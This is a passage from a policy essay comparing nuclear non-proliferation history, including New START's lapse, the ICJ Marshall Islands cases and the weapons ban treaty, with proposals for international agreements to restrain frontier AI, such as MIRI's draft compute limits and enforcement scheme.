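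New START also shows how each side can lose what it gets in return for restraint. Besides the warhead limit, the treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 it offered to keep the numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries with no binding cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. The federation calculates that both could nearly double their deployed arsenals if they fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it thinks this very unlikely.

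Hours after New START expired, Trump called for a new treaty rather than an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). Russian officials said they would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. At the NPT conference that May, an early draft called on both countries to start negotiating a successor. Geo.tv (2026) reports that the final draft, which the conference failed to adopt, omitted this call.

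Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation when they met in Shenzhen in November. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five nuclear powers had gone further in 2022, when they named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Рябков*, 2026). Trump acknowledged the difficulty: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them" (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

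China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. It refuses to accept limits until the other two have cut their arsenals substantially. Although China is one of the privileged states under the NPT, it treats the United States and Russia as the critics advise a weaker party to treat stronger ones.

### What the duty requires

The nuclear powers' simplest reply to the charge that they broke their word is that they never promised to disarm. Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that Article VI requires only a sincere effort to negotiate. The drafting history partly supports him, since Mexico had deliberately asked for negotiations rather than results. American officials add that the article binds every party, and that non-nuclear states must also help to create the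 conditions for disarmament. All five powers similarly said in 2022 that they wanted a security environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament". The United States, Britain and France also point to how much their own arsenals have shrunk.

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, read the duty more strictly. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest part of that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to disarmament (reprinted in *Annex V ICJ Advisory Opinion*, 2015). They reasoned that the duty was to reach a result through negotiation.

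The opinion was advisory, not binding. Ford also objected that the judges had gone beyond the question, because the General Assembly hadn't asked about disarmament. In practice, no government can conclude a negotiation alone, so if talks fail, each participant can blame the rest, and an outsider will struggle to tell which of them broke the duty. It is easier to tell whether talks are happening at all. The nuclear powers did badly on that test in 2026, even by Ford's reading, because, as the Arms Control Association notes, none of the three largest was negotiating with any other.

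The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice. On 24 April 2014 its government filed nine applications, one against each nuclear-armed state, for failing to negotiate disarmament (the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* describes them). The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance, with some exceptions, and none of the other six states agreed to appear.

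The remaining three cases ended on 5 October 2016 without any finding on disarmament. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) explains that, in the British case, the judges held that Britain and the Marshall Islands had no dispute. Under the majority's test, a dispute existed only if Britain had known, or must have known, before the filing that the Marshall Islands opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech it had given in Mexico two months earlier, which accused all nuclear-armed states of neglecting their duty. The majority noted that Britain had not attended the meeting, and thought the speech too general because it did not say what Britain in particular had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote again decided the case.

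Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, accused the court of having "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The Marshall Islands might have fixed the defect by sending Britain a letter and filing again. But in February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's authority, excluding cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four NPT nuclear powers also take part. Almost half a century after the NPT came into force, the weaker side still had no court that could rule on whether the stronger side had kept its promise.

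### States that refused the terms

India objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before anyone signed it. Its diplomats cited the threat from China, and they argued that the growth of existing arsenals was also proliferation and that a fair treaty would restrict it along with the spread of weapons to new countries. India was willing to accept limits if the nuclear powers also accepted limits on a fixed schedule. In 1988 its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, presented a plan to the UN under which the nuclear powers would eliminate their weapons in stages by 2010, while countries able to build nuclear weapons would promise not to. The nuclear powers did not take it up. India rejected the test-ban treaty in 1996 partly because it contained no timetable for disarmament. It tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the decision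 in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

India's refusal to join the NPT left it largely shut out of civil nuclear trade for three decades after its 1974 nuclear explosion, when supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India from the restrictions, although it still hadn't joined the treaty. India ended up with the trade that Article IV offers to members and with an arsenal that Kristensen and colleagues put at 190 warheads. By keeping the option to build nuclear weapons, India got better terms in 2008 than it would have got in 1968.

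Few countries could copy this. India had a large scientific establishment, and by 2008 Washington wanted India on its side because of the country's market and strategic position. India's refusal also gave Pakistan a reason to refuse, and Pakistan now has about 170 warheads, aimed mostly at India. Refusing kept India out of an unequal bargain, but it did not secure the equal one India had asked for or make the five nuclear powers disarm any faster.

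Other states tried to write the equal bargain themselves. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans every party from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It came into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. A nuclear-armed state could join by agreeing to destroy its weapons on a fixed schedule, which the members have limited to ten years.

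No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend ever to join and that the treaty ignored the security conditions that make deterrence necessary. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons, but that could take a long time. The treaty has little immediate force for the reason the critics give. Nearly all its members had already renounced the bomb under the NPT, so although they could write equal terms, they had nothing left to withhold to make the nuclear powers accept them.

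### The same objection in AI

Critics make both complaints about proposals to limit AI. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that no rival can be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They think the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They do not expect a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. Hatz also cites Emery-Xu and colleagues, who warn that a club of advanced states could divide the world into tiers.

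In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, while most of the world, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced caps. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed largely shut out. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to start complying with it.

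China raises this objection most often. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The same month President Lula of Brazil told the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

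These statements are mostly about export controls and access, and they don't show that China or Brazil would reject a limit that also bound the United States. China can call itself the weaker party in talks with Washington, but compared with Brazil or Kenya it is one of the leaders whose lead a freeze would protect.

Whether a limit would lock in the current ranking depends on its form. If every party stopped where it stood, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. Under a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the others could continue until they reached it, which would take China about seven months by Epoch AI's estimate of its lag. A ceiling would still favour the Americans, who have more chips and could run many more copies of an equally good model. But it would be much less like the NPT, which never allowed the states without nuclear weapons to catch up.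 Critics also have to compare a freeze with what would happen without one, and a country that is falling further behind would lose less from a freeze than from a continued race.

The objection to accepting limits before the other side delivers on its promise is strong for some parties and weak for others. China could realistically develop frontier AI, so it has something to give up, as would a company close behind the leader. Most states without frontier AI do not. If Kenya promised never to train a frontier model, the leading states would gain almost nothing, so they would offer almost nothing in return, whether in advance or later. Such a state loses little by accepting a vague promise and is unlikely to get a better one by holding out alone.

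### Payment before or alongside restraint

If the problem is that the weaker side must give something up first, the stronger side could provide benefits earlier. In the invented example used for the vague promise, a state gave up a capability worth 10 and gained 3 from others' restraint. If it also received access worth 7 on signing, it could accept the deal even if it didn't believe the stronger side's promise.

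The two sides could also exchange in stages, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads in 1991, gave them up partly on this basis. Under a statement it signed with Russia and the United States in January 1994, it would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations over the same period. If the fuel had stopped, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads. It had no similar way to enforce the security promises it also received. This method suits AI restraint fairly well, because a party can receive access for each month that it refrains. But if the exchange stops, the party cannot recover the development time it has already given up.

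Chips are the most obvious thing to deliver. Cullen O'Keefe modelled his "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024) on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", as Hatz notes. A government with chips in its own data centre can use them for any purpose, and a foreign provider cannot easily withdraw them.

The supplier risks giving the recipient the means to break its promise. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Chips supplied as a reward for restraint could similarly be used to train the models that the recipient had promised not to build. The recipient's worry is that the chips may come late. G42, an Emirati AI company, began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 to satisfy Washington. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April, but the US Commerce Department did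 not authorise a large sale of Nvidia's leading chips to G42 itself until November 2025, long after G42 had done its part.

A leader could instead hand over a copy of a model. The leader could not switch off the copy as it could API access, and the recipient could adapt it to its own languages and public services. But the copy would lose value quickly. If the length of tasks that the newest models can complete keeps doubling every four months, a year-old model will handle tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest one can. The leader would have to keep delivering newer models, so the weaker side would again depend on a promise. Each delivery would also put a powerful model beyond its maker's control, where someone could remove its safeguards or steal it.

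Money is more flexible, because a poor country could spend it on whatever it needed most and would benefit even if it never used AI much. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away a share of any extraordinary profits, for instance profits above 1% of the world's economic output. But those profits may never appear, and a company that earned them might not be willing to share them, so a critic of Article VI would see the commitment as another promise.

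Annual payments into a common fund, starting when the agreement is signed, would avoid that, as would shares in the companies, transferred at the outset. But shares would give the weaker states a financial interest in the leading companies' growth. A government that relied on dividends from a frontier developer might be reluctant to insist that the developer slow down.

### Agreements that start with middle powers

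Under all of these offers, the leading state still decides what it will give. Some proposals try to change that by having middle powers agree among themselves first. These are countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but no top frontier AI developers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such countries start an agreement without either superpower, restrict trade in AI supplies with countries outside it, and increase the pressure as more join.

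Under this approach, the weaker side would keep its bargaining power until the leaders had agreed to limits of their own. It could also write the first draft, which the non-nuclear states could not do in 1967. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has the chip plants, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory, and Japan makes important chemicals. If those four acted together, they could slow both leading states, which gives them leverage that most parties to the nuclear prohibition treaty lack. Without them, an agreement among middle powers would be a statement of principle, and the leading states could ignore it as the nuclear powers have ignored the prohibition treaty.

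All four depend on the United States for their defence, and all but Taiwan have formal alliances with it. The United States also has leverage over the supply chain. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines partly in San Diego, and American export rules apply to foreign products that contain enough American technology. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has withheld licences to export those machines to China since 2019. It has not tried to block sales to American customers.

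## The view that only precise and verified limits are worth signing

Other supporters of restraint would reject a vague promise even from a government they trusted. They are worried about a technology so dangerous that a single violation could be disastrous, and they think an agreement protects nobody from it unless each party can measure what the others are doing.

Many people count the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a success even though four countries have nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement, think an AI agreement could not survive even one such failure. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They compare a single ASI built outside the agreement to a mass nuclear exchange.

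The more parties that could build a dangerous system, the more reliable each must be to keep the chance of any violation low. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty governments and companies could each build one, and each independently has a 98% chance of keeping its promise not to. The chance that all twenty keep it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To bring the chance of any violation below 5%, each party would have to be about 99.7% reliable. Regular reviews and diplomatic embarrassment might produce 98% reliability, but it is hard to see how they could produce 99.7%.

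The argument is much weaker if the harm from AI grows with the number of powerful systems. An agreement that most parties keep would then still prevent most of the harm, and a vague promise might be worth having. Scher and colleagues, who don't claim that catastrophe is certain, argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because nuclear regulators already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

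Numerical limits also prevent quarrels about wording. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They could still argue about the size of a particular explosion, but the limit itself was clear.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

MIRI published its fifteen-article draft in November 2025 and its *Summary* in May 2026. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test for. It therefore limits the computation used in training and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

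| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping AI chips together in a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and a move to a monitored site |

Post-training is further training of a model after its first large training run. The draft also applies the term to any training of a model that predates the agreement. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI, are roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

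The ban would start below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using all these models. Nobody could recall the ones already released for download, so the draft tries to stop anyone from improving them much.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Under the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so sixteen of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule within about a week, but could not train a banned new model in any practical time. The chip limit is less effective against banned post-training, because sixteen chips would pass the 10²³ FLOP limit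 in 73 days.

Each government would have 120 days to find its chip clusters, register them, and gather them into monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

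Limiting computation alone would not keep AI at its current level, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in a little over four years someone could achieve with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, and would not have to report it.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered machines, and better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top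 AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

Their main precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. Since 1946 it has treated information about atomic weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would raise the same question about a far larger field.

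Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a government could abuse the power to track scientists and concentrate chips. But they argue that an unrestricted race would be worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That will persuade readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Those who don't will object that the surveillance would definitely happen, while the tyranny it is meant to prevent is speculative.

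### Who would decide, and how they would enforce it

A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day, keeping the register of chips and a list of permitted training techniques, testing new models and proposing changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days.

The technical body would sit under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that a small council can respond faster.

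Unanimity would also let each of the two countries block enforcement against itself. A challenge inspection, made at short notice on a suspected site, would need both votes, so China and the United States could each block one on its own territory. The draft models its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. On a plain reading, the MIRI council couldn't find either member in breach without that member's vote. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services, to which the draft gives a large role.

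Enforcement would start with one government notifying the other of a concern. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that didn't resolve the concern, the council could order more monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The strongest responses, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI could take them against members or non-members without first asking the council. The acting member would have to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first, unless time was short. It would also have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would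 review the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is legally doubtful because the article covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members of the agreement might waive their own right to object, but they could not waive it for a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would act against such a threat anyway, and that a written rule makes the threat clearer and its misuse less likely. The rule might well deter a reckless government, but it would also give a strong country a ready justification for bombing a weak one's data centre, and either council member could block a finding that the strong country had gone too far.

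### How a university would get permission to train a model

Suppose Brazil has joined and a Brazilian university wants to train a new Portuguese-language model with 5×10²³ FLOP. That is half the banned level but fifty times the reporting threshold. Training would take a year on sixteen H100s. To finish in a month, the university would need about 200 H100s, worth roughly $6 million at 2025 prices, so it would have to train the model at a registered site.

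Before training began, Brazil would send the technical body the university's code and an estimate of the computation, and give the body's staff supervised access to all the data. If the staff could not see enough of the data, they could refuse permission.

Inspectors representing the United States and China would then check on site that the code used only techniques on the permitted list. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. Brazil could take a complaint to the council, but the country that refused would have a veto there.

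If both approved, the university could start the run, making only small changes that the technical body had accepted in advance. The technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour seemed worrying. It would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. The inspectors could not take data away, but the two leading AI powers would still learn a good deal about how everyone else was building models.

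The university might try to save money by adapting an open-weight model that predates the agreement. The draft would count that as post-training, so a run of the same size would be five times over the limit and illegal. A medical model might face fewer obstacles, since the technical body could presume approval for particular uses it considered safe, though either country could again veto this.

Exact limits can come with very different distributions of power. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It has the same training limits but would treat the university much better. An international agency would decide whether to allow the run, under a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would decide by majority, so no single country could refuse the run. If the agency didn't answer within thirty days, the run would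 be approved, although the agency could extend the deadline. It would also keep the details of the run confidential unless it found a violation.

### What the leaders and the others would give up

The MIRI draft would require far more of the leading states than the NPT did. The United States and China would both have to stop training frontier models as soon as it took effect. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages. The draft also addresses the complaint that the weaker side has to go first, because its limits would apply to the leaders at the same time as everyone else.

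However, the leaders would keep much of their lead. The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train their existing models, which they could keep running. A newcomer could never train a model of the same level. Brazil could use the best open-weight models but could not build one like them, and China would remain behind the United States.

Control would be just as uneven. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. If the United States and China agreed on an amendment, it would take effect for everyone. Under the NPT, the five nuclear powers can block an amendment but cannot impose one.

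In return, later members would mainly get access to AI chips for permitted work, with a presumption that the technical body would approve each sale. Sales to outsiders would face a presumption of refusal. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop renting chips to outsiders or giving them access to models. Equipment for making chips would be harder to get, since every sale, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Only council members would have to pay for the regular budget.

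A working agreement would make most countries safer whether or not they signed, so their main reason to sign has to be access to chips.

A few countries could ask for more. The council can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues mention states with "specific leverage over AI development" as candidates. The Netherlands could plausibly demand a seat in return for its control over ASML's exports. Taiwan is in a weaker position, despite its chip plants, because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does under the NPT, but it would then have duties without a vote.

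### An earlier draft and a conditional one

The MIRI draft had a simpler predecessor in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a ban on models above 10²⁴ FLOP and national regulation of those above 10²¹. It was stricter than the later draft in one respect, because it banned possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. It would have outlawed GPT-4, then the leading model.

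The enforcement was much softer. Governments would report their own concentrations of chips and regulate their own developers, so a Brazilian university would have needed only Brazil's approval for its run. They would also promise to negotiate "in good faith" to set up an international agency. Another article largely copies Article VI of the NPT, replacing the nuclear arms race with an AI one. Miotti's proposal set an exact limit but relied for verification on the kind of promise that supporters of exact limits distrust. Two years later, MIRI specified the institutions he had left to negotiation.

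A more recent proposal would let frontier work continue until auditors found a reason to stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a compute threshold above which auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, thinks that both the United States and China would have to join, and that the rules should ideally cover military models too. Both countries would give up much less than under the MIRI draft, and might never have to stop frontier work.

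Anyone with the right records can check a training run against a numerical limit, but it is harder to decide when a risk has become unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues report that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. They cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. It might answer questions about biology very well and still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. A government whose companies had just built the best model in the world would have a strong reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring.

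National institutes may also be able to closely examine only the models built in their own countries. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models.

Scher and colleagues object to any plan that waits for danger to appear. Nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. An advantage of the conditional treaty is that governments don't have to halt a very profitable industry before anyone has shown them the danger. The treaty is the better choice if tests would give a clear warning in time, but so far there is little evidence that they would.

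### Objections to exact limits

Critics of compute thresholds say that any number will soon be out of date. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. They also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think governments may need to revise a threshold as often as every couple of months.

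Supporters reply that an inaccurate limit is still useful if someone can correct it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test new models and adjust the limits, and the research ban would slow the rate at which those limits become outdated. But either Washington or Beijing could veto a stricter limit, so the limits would stay current only as long as both agreed to tighten them.

A harder problem is that models can now do better by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not prevent. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much just by running. They warned that more capable models would require controls on how people use AI, which would be more intrusive. If the length of tasks models can complete kept doubling every four months, it grew more than tenfold between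 then and November 2026. An agreement signed now would probably need some of those controls.

The most obvious objection, which Scher and colleagues concede, is that neither leading state wants such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes a gradual route in the meantime. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking the chips within their borders. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

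The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, and their reported understanding on military decisions would fit in the first. Neither government has offered to give notice of training runs. The early stages also closely resemble what defenders of vague promises recommend. Those defenders and the advocates of precise, verified limits could support the same first steps and disagree only later, when the defenders were ready to settle for regular talks.

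AI companies have a more practical worry, that competitors outside the agreement will overtake them. Scher and colleagues think this worry is justified if restraint is partial. By their estimate, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

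They would respond by denying chips to outsiders and, as a last resort, by using force. Denying chips could work better than today's American export controls because China, the country most likely to build a rival chip industry, would be inside the agreement and helping to enforce it. A company's domestic competitors would also have to stop when it did, so it would not lose customers to a more reckless one.

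None of this removes the risk that a member will use chips it already has to secretly prepare to leave or openly start a banned project. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. With the chips still in place, a country that broke the agreement could move quickly, and the others would have little time to notice and stop it.

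## The view that restraint comes from power, not exchange

Scher and colleagues would keep force in reserve in case promises fail. Other scholars think restraint depends mostly on pressure from the start. In their view, strong states decide what they want, write it into a treaty, and get weaker states to sign. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, cites a blunt version of this view from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who holds that international institutions simply reflect the calculations of the powerful. If he is right, non-possessing states gain little by haggling over the wording of a leader's promise. They would do better to ask what the leader wants from them and what it could do if they refused.

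### How the superpowers enforced the NPT

Scholars usually describe the NPT either as a grand bargain between the nuclear powers and everyone else, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers run for their own benefit. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two views in a game-theoretic model. Most states in the model prefer a world with few nuclear powers, so they comply willingly. A few want the bomb whatever the others do. The superpowers coerce those few, which reassures the rest that their own restraint won't leave them at a disadvantage. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without it.

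Each superpower also needed the other to restrain its own allies. If the United States had pressed its allies to forgo nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union let its allies build them, the United States would have borne the burden and the Soviet bloc would have gained the weapons. Coe and Vaynman therefore call the arrangement collusion. They trace the motive to trouble inside the two alliances: France defied the United States within NATO, China quarrelled with the Soviet Union, and both superpowers decided that nuclear-armed allies were harder to manage than they had expected.

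For evidence, Coe and Vaynman use records of the NPT negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They report that the reactions fit the model and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier statistical studies had not found.

Verdier describes the pressure on South Korea, which announced in the 1970s that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, promised to keep its forces in the country, and blocked the sale. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975–76.

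He models the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. In simplified form, a state compares *g*, what it would gain by arming against a rival, with *b*, the benefits of signing, and *s*, the penalty for staying out. It signs if

b + s ≥ g.

If *g* is 6, the weaker state will sign for a benefit of 6, or for a benefit of 2 with a penalty of 4 for refusing. The nuclear powers may well prefer the second offer, since they never have to carry out a threat that works (though Verdier assumes that they also give something up to make a threat credible). The second offer leaves the weaker state 4 worse off, so a long list of members doesn't show that the members got a fair exchange.

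| Gain from arming | What the superpowers did | Verdier's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offered the treaty on its standard terms | Sweden, Mexico, Morocco |
| Intermediate | Added guarantees, aid or threats for each state separately | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine |
| High | Left the state outside and restricted its nuclear supplies | India, Pakistan, Israel |

Verdier leaves Article VI out of the model, remarking that the superpowers never fulfilled it, and still finds that costs and incentives of this kind help explain which states joined.

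Sweden's nuclear restraint is hard to explain by power alone. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly, that it didn't want to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Nobody had to coerce Sweden, which wanted the great powers to restrain West Germany because it could not do so itself. A weaker state can welcome an unequal treaty for that reason, which is why Coe and Vaynman include the bargain as well as the cartel in their model.

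Historians also dispute the motive. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that French and Chinese defiance mattered less than Coe and Vaynman think. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, he says, both sides badly needed to stabilise Europe, and Moscow's main worry was always Germany. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, points out that enforcement sometimes came second to other priorities. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

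Nuti's objection matters for AI because he makes cooperation depend on the two rivals being equally vulnerable, and the United States still thinks it is ahead. In the nuclear case, Washington and Moscow put pressure on third countries, including each other's friends and their own, whereas in AI Washington puts most of its pressure on Beijing, the partner it would need for any collusion. Chinese companies also publish open-weight models that anyone can download. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding even nuclear cooperation.

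### Whether major powers have ever limited themselves

The power view predicts that strong states will restrain others much more readily than themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for exceptions among about forty arms control agreements, from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 to the nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017. They found no clear case of an agreement that bound major powers, limited the development of a weapon as well as its deployment, and covered a powerful technology for which those powers had no ready military substitute.

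The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes close, since it bans development and the major powers signed it. But they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. British analysts had judged that germ weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent beyond the hydrogen bomb. The convention had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and few planners at the time thought such weapons would be effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that wouldn't have worked well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look workable.

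The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to dismiss. Battleships were the main measure of sea power, yet the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap many of them, stop building them for ten years, and keep later ones below 35,000 tons. They had partial substitutes and went on to build cruisers and aircraft carriers. But nearly every weapon has a partial substitute, so a sceptic could use that argument to explain away almost any treaty. The list also omits restraint without an agreement. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a convention, though that example rather supports the power view, because the United States no longer wanted them.

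Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a small country that gives up a weapon can rely on a great power's guarantee to protect it, while a great power has nobody to protect it. A great power also loses less if a weak country cheats, because the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first.

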